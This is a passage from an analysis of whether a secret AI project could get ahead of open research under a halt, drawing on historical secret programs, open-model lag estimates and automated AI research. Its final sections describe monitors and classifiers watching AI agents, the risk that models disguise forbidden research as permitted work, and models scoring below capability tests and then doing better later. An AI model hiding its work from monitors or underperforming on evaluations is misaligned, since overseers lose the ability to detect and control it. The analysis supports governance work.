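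The likelihood of a low-compute method is still a matter of judgement. Most participants on both sides agree that today's methods depend heavily on scale, and the expense of confirming ideas in large training runs supports this. But the transformer needed less computation than one modern chip can do in a day, and for years afterwards nobody knew how valuable it was. A secret program with a few hundred good researchers would probably spend most of its time confirming small improvements that researchers who publish were also about to find. Its best chance of a large lead would be an idea so efficient that it could be confirmed without large training runs.

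## Secret and closed programs that built on open work

Several past secret programs that started from published work offer a check on the estimates of what a hidden AI project could discover. The histories of stealth aircraft, secret cryptography and the atomic bomb mostly suggest that borrowing helps a program get past published work, although Soviet microelectronics is quite a good counterexample.

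### A Soviet theory in an American aircraft

In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book in Moscow on how waves scatter from objects with sharp edges. Engineers could already estimate how strongly a flat surface reflects radar, but their method was inaccurate near edges, where waves bend and spread out. His book gave a correction. The US Air Force translated it in 1971.

Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed's secretive Skunk Works division, read the translation a few years later. Ben Rich, who ran the division, tells the story in his 1994 memoir, *Skunk Works*. Overholser saw that if an aircraft were made entirely of flat panels, a computer could add up the contributions of the panels and edges to predict how large the aircraft would look on radar. He and a colleague wrote the program within weeks. Computers of the time couldn't do the same for curved surfaces,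 which is why the first stealth aircraft had a faceted shape.

Lockheed borrowed the theory and added the computer model, the design, radar-absorbing coatings and flight controls that could keep an unstable shape in the air. For the first stage, in 1975, the Pentagon's research agency gave Lockheed and its rival Northrop only $1.5 million each to compete for the work. A test aircraft flew in 1977, the F-117 entered service in 1983, and the Air Force admitted that it existed in 1988.

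The United States was the only country with a stealth fighter of its own design in service until China introduced the J-20 in 2017. Secrecy explains only the first few years of the American lead, since the government announced in 1980 that it was working on stealth. After that, rivals mostly lacked the materials, the manufacturing skill and the money.

The Soviet Union had the theory first and could read it in the original language. Lockheed got ahead by using the theory to design aircraft, which is the kind of original research that borrowing supposedly doesn't help with.

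### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key that decodes it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed in a secret paper in January 1970 that this was possible in principle. He later said he got the idea from a wartime Bell Telephone report on disguising a phone call by having the recipient add noise to the line.

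Ellis didn't know how to make such a system. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found a way in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product, n. The sender encodes a message m as:

c = mⁿ mod n

This is the remainder after dividing mⁿ by n. Anyone who knows p and q can reverse the step, but nobody knows a fast way to do it from n alone. The mathematics was centuries old and standard in number theory textbooks. In January 1974, Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, found a different method that let two people agree on a shared key over an open line.

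Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a version of Williamson's method in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a slightly more general form of Cocks's method in April 1977. GCHQ was therefore ahead by nearly seven years on the idea and about three years on each working method. Three people did the GCHQ work, and none of them worked on it full-time for long.

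GCHQ seems to have gained very little from its lead. The calculations were too slow for the computers of the time, and the agency kept the work secret until 1997. Researchers working in the open also thought of digital signatures, an important use that the early GCHQ papers don't discuss.

Cocks's method stayed private for 41 months. In the earlier model, with the same four-month absorption lag, a program whose findings stayed private that long would break even at a u of about 0.1 instead of a third. GCHQ's findings stayed private for so long partly because hardly anyone outside government was working on cryptography. Once a few academics took up the problem, they solved it within two or three years. A halt on AI research would similarly reduce the number of people doing open research.

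### A variant of a published attack

In 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Its makers had forged a digital signature that let it pass as a Microsoft update. They did this by exploiting a weakness in MD5, a function that turns a file into a short fingerprint.

Academics had been publishing attacks on MD5 since 2004, and in 2008 a team used one to forge a web certificate. Marc Stevens, a member of that team, examined the signature in the Flame malware and reported in *Counter-cryptanalysis* (2013) that its makers had used a previously unseen variant of a published type of attack, so they had evidently done their own cryptographic research. The cost of that research is unknown. American officials told the *Washington Post* that the United States and Israel had built Flame.

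Flame is weaker evidence than it first appears against the view that a secret program can at most match open research. The variant was private for at least two years, but open researchers had already shown that they could forge a certificate. Flame's makers had found another way to do roughly the same thing. Secrecy helped them mainly by keeping their victims from knowing that anyone was using it.

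### Three bomb programs and the same papers

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Within months, physicists in several countries had explained the process in print and shown that it releases more neutrons, which meant a chain reaction might be possible. By the middle of 1940, American physicists had agreed to hold back their papers on the subject.

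The Manhattan Project therefore began with the basic physics and had to discover most of the rest, including how to produce plutonium, separate the useful form of uranium and make a bomb from either. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, so the lead lasted four years.

German scientists started from the same papers in the same year but never built a reactor that sustained a chain reaction. Their government had decided in 1942 that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to matter, and it gave them a small fraction of what the Americans spent. The published physics was enough to start both programs, but the result depended on the work each program added.

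American secrecy was also a clue that the bomb program existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A state would take the same risk if its best AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, but not if it staffed its program with people who had never published much.

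The Soviet nuclear program began by copying the American one. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a history written to draw lessons for AI policy, describes its two main sources. One was the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that the American government published five days after the attack on Hiroshima. Soviet managers used it as a guide to the methods, a checklist of the problems they would have to solve and a textbook for thousands of engineers. The other was espionage, which brought in about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two spies separately delivered the American plutonium bomb design, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. Stalin chose to follow the American route because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable.

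Theft clearly took the Soviet program further than published work alone would have. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably saved time, but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without it within a few more years. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the stolen plutonium design also let Soviet engineers manage with poorer ore. A hidden AI project short of chips might get similar help from a method that needed fewer of them.

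The Soviet engineers who had copied the first bomb did original work very soon afterwards, as the earlier discussion of absorptive capacity would predict. They tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951, and their own thermonuclear device in 1953. They were still about three years behind the Americans in testing a full two-stage hydrogen bomb.

### Soviet microelectronics

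The Soviet Union did much worse with computer chips. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes how Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet electronics, received an early Texas Instruments chip from an engineer who had studied in America. Shokin ordered his staff to copy it exactly, and copying became the industry's policy. The government later did the same with computers. IBM announced its System/360 in 1964, and the Soviet bloc began producing its imitation around 1972, after IBM had announced a successor.

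The Soviet chip industry had plenty of scientists, a purpose-built city outside Moscow and spies who supplied it with Western chips and machines, but it remained years behind. When the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, a copy that takes five years to produce has less than a fifth as many components as the newest chip. Miller argues that this is why copying kept Soviet engineers permanently behind.

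Engineers also couldn't learn much about how to make a chip by examining one. They could photograph its circuits under a microscope, but they couldn't see the purity of the chemicals, the machine settings or the tricks that kept the failure rate down. A program that downloads a model's weights without the training recipe is in a similar position, though it can copy the weights perfectly for free.

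It's hard to say how much of the Soviet lag came from copying. Western export controls kept out the best manufacturing equipment, there was almost no consumer market to pay for large-scale production, and Soviet factories had trouble with quality in many other industries. Soviet engineers might have fallen just as far behind with their own designs. Copying does seem to have left them with less practice at original work, which fits the finding by Acemoglu and colleagues that institutions suited to imitation hold a country back when it is near the technological frontier.

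| Program | Borrowed | Added | Resources | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealth aircraft | theory of edges, published 1962 | computer model, design, coatings | $1.5 million for the first stage, far more later | 34 years until a rival had its own in service |
| GCHQ cryptography | old number theory, a wartime report | the idea and two working methods | three people | about 3 to 7 years |
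| Flame | published attacks on MD5 | a new variant | unknown, probably a state's | at least 2 years for the variant, unclear for the capability |
| Manhattan Project | fission physics, published 1939 | plutonium, uranium separation, bomb designs | $2 billion, over 100,000 people | 4 years |
| Soviet microelectronics | Western chips and computers | relatively little | a large state industry | none, stayed years behind |

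Soviet copying worked better for the bomb than for chips, perhaps mostly because the frontier moved faster in chips, as Nelson and Phelps's equation would predict. A bomb built to the 1945 design was still effective in 1949, but a working copy of a 1964 computer was obsolete by 1972. Under a halt, a secret AI program would be more like the bomb program, while under an agreement that let open research continue, it would be more like the chip industry.

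### Does secrecy itself help?

These programs might have got ahead despite their secrecy, since people who can't talk to colleagues usually make slower progress. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* that secrecy can also help, for reasons that have more to do with blame than knowledge.

Their theory is about internal secrecy, meaning that people in a government agency keep information from their own colleagues and superiors. Suppose a researcher has an idea that probably won't work but would be very valuable if it did, and that would look reckless or wasteful if it became public. In an open agency, the researcher needs a manager's permission even to run a small test, and the manager says no to avoid blame. In a secret agency, the researcher can run the test without asking and go to the manager only if the results are good.

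A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this changes the decision. Say the test has a 5 percent chance of producing something worth 100 to the agency, and approving it would bring the manager 10 in blame. The expected gain of 5 is less than the blame, so the manager says no. If the researcher runs the test secretly and takes most of the blame, the manager's share might be only 2. That is less than the expected gain, so the manager is better off not asking what the researcher is doing.

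In Joseph and Poznansky's mathematical model, researchers may hide their work even when they and their managers want exactly the same thing, and managers may choose not to check even when checking is free and perfectly accurate. A manager who checked would have to stop the work or accept responsibility for it.

Joseph and Poznansky's successful example is CORONA, the first American spy satellite. Air Force officers proposed it inside their own service, where funding was relatively open. The secretary of the Air Force knew that Congress was watching him and that he would be blamed if it failed, and the proposal was rejected. The project survived because the CIA could pay for it secretly. They treat this as close to a natural experiment, since the same idea went through an open institution and a secret one.

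This gives a secret program an advantage beyond borrowed research and compute, because it may try ideas that open institutions won't fund. In AI the advantage is probably small now, since private companies and their investors already fund much risky research and don't answer to Congress for each failure. Under a halt it could be much larger, because open researchers who proposed forbidden work would face prosecution and only hidden programs would test such ideas.

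### Failures that left no record

The same theory predicts that secret agencies will have some terrible failures, and the other main case in *Secret Innovation* is one of them. In the early 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union and China had learned to control people's minds. In 1953 the CIA set up a program called MKULTRA to catch up. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, gave the chemist Sidney Gottlieb $300,000, exempt from normal financial controls, and supervised him very little. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge, and an Army employee died after one of these experiments. After nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to be useful.

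MKULTRA was trying to catch up with rivals who weren't ahead. A program that can't discuss its work with outsiders is more likely to make this mistake and slower to notice it. An AI project might use its few chips to chase a breakthrough that it wrongly believes a foreign laboratory has made.

Gottlieb destroyed the MKULTRA files on the orders of the CIA's director, Richard Helms, and historians know about the program only from surviving fragments and later testimony. Successful secret programs are much easier to find than failed ones, because agencies rarely announce research that went nowhere. The F-117 flew in the Gulf War, which was widely televised, and GCHQ had good reason to claim credit for public-key cryptography once others had made it famous.

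The cases show that a secret program can start from published work and get ahead of it, but they provide almost no evidence of how often this happens. GCHQ's success is a worrying precedent if it was one of five such attempts, but much less worrying if it was one of five hundred. Joseph and Poznansky chose their cases to illustrate a theory, so we can't estimate the rate from those either.

### Closed AI companies as a living test

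Today's leading AI companies are a test case with less of this problem, because outsiders can see how well their models perform. These companies read the open research and withhold much of their own. Their models have been ahead of the best open models for most of the past few years, and they still regularly combine published methods with private ones, which suggests that borrowing remains useful after a program catches up with open work. Several groups have tried to measure how far ahead these companies are.

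Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, it looked back to the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To test for significance, it repeatedly resampled its test results and recalculated all the scores. It counted the closed model as significantly better unless the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

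This rule is generous to open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model, on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which had come out five months before Kimi K2.6.

The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The open model's lag could therefore be put at four months, if measured by how recently the frontier was statistically indistinguishable from it, or at more than eight, if measured by how long OpenAI took to improve by about that many points.

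Mozilla's estimate uses data from METR, which measures the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which it succeeds on half its attempts. Mozilla fitted trends to the open and closed models and found that the open ones lag by about 4.4 months. It calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. In the fit, closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag makes their horizons 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as those of open models. If the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about 7 hours.

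In the same fit, the horizons of open models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but this projection is uncertain because it rests on so few measurements. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a separate analysis, pointed out that METR's latest test of a Chinese model dated from November 2025, and most of the leading open models are Chinese.

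The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used a simpler method in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given open model's score or higher to when the open model's weights became public. He used an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

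The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93. This may explain part of the difference between his release-day figure and Epoch's average over all days. If a new leading open model came out every four months, and each was 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be about four months.

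Raschka also lists lags at release for earlier models, including 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which was the best American open model in December 2026. A program that used only American open models would have been about six months behind.

### Public tests and private tests

The largest estimates of how far open models trail closed ones come from tests whose questions are not public. *How far behind are open models* used 17 sets of tests and about 110 measurements. For each test, it calculated the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model first doing the same. The recent gap was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

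| Source | What it compares | Open models' lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | combined score, averaged over January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | length of tasks in METR's data | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models* | nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
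| *How far behind are open models* | eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Open developers may have trained for the public tests, or failed to remove test questions from their training data, which would make their models look better than they are. But people who run private tests often reach open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty setups can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one of the private tests. Both problems exaggerate the gap on private tests, so the true gap could be between the two figures. The analysts suspect that the gap on real work is larger than either figure, but they call this speculation.

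Studies also disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that open developers were catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into the eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). In each new era, they say, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model.

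Both findings can be true, because matching the first closed model of an era is easier than matching the current best. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it. Measurements therefore depend a good deal on when they are taken.

### Models that companies haven't released

All these measurements start from the day a closed model became available to customers. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that companies keep each major model in-house for months before that. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and the company planned to hold it back for months. Delaney and Acharya expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, because a company whose AI speeds up its own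 research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors.

If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open developers release a model that matches it four months after that, the company has a seven-month lead over what others can download. The gap between the laboratories themselves is smaller, because open developers also have unreleased models. But a secret program that relies on downloads has to wait for the weights, so the full seven months applies to it.

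On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on a type of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The company said that unreleased Claude models had found the results and that they posed no practical threat, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). Two days later, the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had privately told the government about other, previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* says it wasn't clear how significant these were or which companies had found them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agencies behind the warning also said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

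Half a century after GCHQ's secret work in cryptography, private organisations also had findings in the field that open researchers did not. They told the government and published part of the work, whereas a secret program would have kept all of it secret.

### What the companies have that a hidden program lacks

Closed companies have advantages that a hidden program would find very hard to copy. They can buy chips openly, hire the best-known researchers and pay for both with revenue from millions of customers. They also learn what to improve from how those customers use their products. These advantages have put them between two and ten months ahead of open models by the measures above, plus however long they hold models back before release. A hidden project with perhaps half a percent of the world's research compute would be very unlikely to match that lead.

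But a hidden program would probably keep its discoveries to itself for longer than a company that sells its models. Cloutier and colleagues say that nothing stays secret forever and the only question is how long copying takes. When a company sells a new kind of model, competitors learn that it is possible, and they can study its answers and train their own models on them. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 matched it about four months later. Outsiders couldn't see Cocks's method, and they took about ten times as long to match it.

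By the earlier estimates, a project with 500,000 chips has a u between 0.005 and 0.07. If its findings stayed private for as long as Cocks's method did, it would be between 1 and 4 months behind the open frontier. If they stayed private for nearly seven years, as Ellis's idea did, it would be almost 2 months ahead by the most optimistic estimate. But in a field as crowded as AI, open researchers seem unlikely to need seven years to find the same thing.

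### A coding model built on a download

A company can also get ahead of the best open models in one field by starting from someone else's open model. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. After outside reports that it was based on Kimi K2.5, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, confirmed this in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Rush also names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

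The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes what the company added to the model it downloaded. Cursor first trained the model further on a large amount of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on long programming tasks, in an environment built to resemble its product as closely as possible. Cursor claims the resulting model matches the best models on two public programming tests.

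Independent tests of the next version support the claim that this approach works. Composer 2.5 is also based on Kimi K2.5, and Artificial Analysis ranked it first on one difficult set of programming tasks and third on its overall index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If the comparison included the leading open models, Composer 2.5 had passed them on those tasks. The ranking doesn't show how long the lead lasted, and open developers released stronger models that summer.

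Cursor was also quick. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January, and Composer 2 was on sale by 20 March. Unless Cursor had access to the model before its release, it turned a public download into a better specialised product within 52 days, or about 1.7 months. The earlier examples assumed an absorption lag of four months. With a lag of 1.7 months and findings that stay private for a year, a program would break even with a u of about 0.14 instead of a third.

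Cursor did this with good data, realistic practice tasks and a good deal of compute for the second stage, some of it through a commercial hosting company. It didn't need a new theory, and it didn't pay for the original training run, which Epoch AI estimates took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A secret program couldn't easily rent the second-stage compute without attracting attention, and it would have no customers to supply realistic tasks. A military or intelligence agency might have something comparable, though, in its classified records and experienced staff in its own field. It could then build a model better than any open one at a particular job, while remaining at or below the open frontier in everything else.

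## When open models can do the research

A program can learn a paper's findings by reading it, but it can also use a downloaded model to work on questions nobody has answered. Cursor's engineers still directed the research behind Composer 2. If a downloaded model could have done that research for them, a program could use borrowed models to do the original work that, under the parity argument, it must do itself.

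This challenge to the parity argument has four steps, and each of them could fail.

1. A capable model can do original AI research with little human help. It might only be able to do the parts that are easy to check.
2. Anyone can download such a model, or soon will be able to. Open models might trail further in research than they do on general tests.
3. A secret program can run enough copies to make a difference. The copies and their experiments both need chips, which the program is short of.
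4. The results put the program ahead of open researchers. But those researchers can download the same model and may find the same things.

### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index that measures how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does all the work. At AL3, a model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. None of the measured work reached AL5.

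Anthropic took the data from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI systems judge AI-generated work and says that no standard method exists. The 26 percent also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much it speeds up research. If Claude finished that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35 percent faster.

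OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities.

METR has since tried to measure the effect on progress itself. It worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to staff and to results from unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant.

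Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. The think tank IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

### Two questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether models can do research when nobody has defined success in advance. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits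 for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for running the model unspent.

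However, the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, good and bad.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Models do much better when a task comes with a score. In one Anthropic project, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher. They recovered 97 percent of the performance normally lost by using the weaker teacher, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a similar amount of time, five to seven days, according to IFP. On another Anthropic test, Claude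 Mythos Preview made training code run about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*.

How much this helps a secret program depends on how much of the work in AI development can be scored, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. A faster version of an existing calculation is easy to check, and several innovations on Barnett's list were of that kind. A new network design is harder to judge, because a small test may not predict how it performs at scale.

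For now, downloaded agents might help a secret program most with absorbing published work, since that is largely engineering. Suppose a project with 500,000 chips has a u of 0.07, the optimistic estimate, and its findings stay private for a year. With an absorption lag of four months, its methods would be about three months behind the open frontier. If agents cut the lag to one month, the project would be almost level with the frontier, even with no improvement in its own research.

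### Whether open models can do the same

All of these results come from closed models. Open models trail closed ones by about four months on general tests, by several measures, but the gap in research may be different.

Research takes many steps, so small differences in reliability compound. A model that gets 99 percent of its steps right completes a hundred in a row without an error about 37 percent of the time, while one that gets 98 percent right does so about 13 percent of the time. The two might look nearly equal on a test of short questions. Companies can also train their models on practice tasks drawn from their own research, and they have little reason to share them. As mentioned earlier, open models trail by eight to ten months on private tests, and research inside a company is more like a private test than a public one.

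AI is improving so fast that it matters a great deal whether open models are four months behind or ten. In December 2026, an open model four months behind would match the Claude that led 26 percent of Anthropic's research work in August, while one ten months behind would match the Claude that led less than 1 percent in February. The comparison is crude because Anthropic's staff also spent those months learning to use their agents, and a secret program would have to learn this for itself.

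The gap in research could also be smaller. Cursor took a downloaded model and made it much better at programming within two months. A secret program could try the same with research engineering, since many of its tasks can be scored automatically. Training a model to choose good questions would be harder.

Even a long lag between closed and open models only delays the problem unless something stops the open releases. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that their companies will fully automate AI research by 2028, according to IFP. If they are right and open models trail by a year, a secret program could download an automated researcher by 2029.

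### Copies need chips, and experiments need more

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. To estimate how many a hidden project could run, suppose that a server with eight H100s can support twenty agents, which is a guess. A group with the sixteen chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could run forty agents, but it would have no chips left for experiments. A project with 500,000 chips could use a tenth of them to run 125,000 agents, about four times Anthropic's number.

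The larger project would have plenty of research labour but would be limited by how many experiments it could run. In the study discussed below, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its 2024 research compute for the final training of its models. Nearly all the rest went on experiments and other training runs that didn't directly produce a released model.

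The need for human supervision is another limit while models work mainly as assistants. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that, in a company study, Anthropic's agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. A secret program with a small staff would have trouble keeping thousands of such agents busy.

Everyone else can run agents too. Suppose AI does all the research work everywhere, and the hidden project has 0.5 percent of the world's research chips. It then has 0.5 percent of both the research labour and the compute for experiments, so the formula used earlier to combine them gives a u of 0.005, however easily labour can replace compute. With 1,000 human researchers, the same project had a u of between 0.005 and 0.022. Automation could therefore leave a hidden project further behind an open world that also automates, because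 the project had a larger share of the world's researchers than it has of the world's chips.

If everyone starts from the same model, they may also find the same things sooner. If automated researchers elsewhere cut the rediscovery time from twelve months to six, a program with a four-month lag would need a u of two thirds, rather than one third, to break even.

A halt would remove both of these disadvantages. Other people would have to stop using AI for forbidden research, but the secret program could continue with any model released before the halt. If its agents did as much work as the whole human research community had done before, its u, measured against the old pace, could be from 0.005 to 0.29, depending on how far labour can make up for missing chips. At the top of that range, the program would make about three and a half months of old-pace progress a year while open research stood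 nearly still. The capability of open models when a halt begins would therefore matter a great deal.

### Whether progress could sustain itself

A secret program would be much more dangerous if its models could build better models, with each generation speeding up the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) calls it recursive self-improvement when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. It says Anthropic has not reached this point and might never reach it.

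Full automation isn't enough for progress to speed itself up, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the models improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when progress would keep accelerating even if the numbers of people and chips stayed fixed. Put simply, their condition is:

r × s × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it at 1 because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. s is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from a model one point better on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. c is the number of points a model gains when methods become about 2.7 times as efficient, and they estimate it at 6.5.

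The condition holds if s is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point better would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. Methods must become roughly 15 percent more efficient to gain a point. In the past, research effort has had to grow by the same proportion for each point to keep progress steady, so a model that added more than that would speed up progress by itself.

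Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high, but even that gain is below the threshold. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but are getting stronger.

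The estimate depends heavily on what staff say. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, Diario Popular reports. A gain of 15 percent a point would compound to a little over ninefold across 16 points, so the highest answers would pass the threshold on that comparison. But the latest model presumably also scored higher than Opus 4.8, which would raise the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that well-calibrated answers are difficult to get from surveys like these.

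A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 percent, with a threshold of 15 percent, a gain leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large as the first, and so on. Including the first, these gains add up to 2.5 times the original. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that can't keep accelerating without more people or chips.

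This helps a hidden project less than it helps a company, because a company can spend the revenue from better models on more chips, which a hidden project can't easily do. With a fixed stock of chips, the project's progress would slow down as improvements got harder to find if its loop were below the threshold, and speed up if it were above. The condition depends on proportions, so a small project could also meet it, although a shortage of compute for experiments would probably lower its s.

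Progress might also speed up only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, where AI can improve only one. If each part takes half the compute and AI makes one ten times as efficient, total compute falls to 55 percent of what it was. Even if AI reduced that part's compute to nothing, half the original total would remain. The same could happen if models can speed up code but can't find better network designs. A secret program might then progress quickly at first and stall.

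### What inspectors would lose and gain

Automated research would take away some of the inspectors' best sources, because whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering both work better when a project employs many people. Scher argues that most AI research now needs experts as well as compute, but would need only compute if models were capable enough. Models are also easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

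But inspectors can watch an AI system much more closely than a person, because, as Scher notes, intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections. Classifiers could scan the prompts and answers of models running on declared chips and flag forbidden research. Anthropic says a monitor already checks every action its agents take on its main internal platform before it is carried out, and that in August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

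Such monitoring works only on chips that inspectors know about. Scher also warns that users or models could disguise forbidden research as something permitted. Automation would probably make declared laboratories easier to inspect but make hidden ones, which were already the more difficult problem, harder to find.

### Keeping research-capable models from spreading

Scher proposes two ways to keep hidden projects from getting automated researchers. The first is to prevent anyone from developing models that can do forbidden research. For example, an agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. He concedes that evaluators can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A model might pass the test and then do better after further training or with better instructions.

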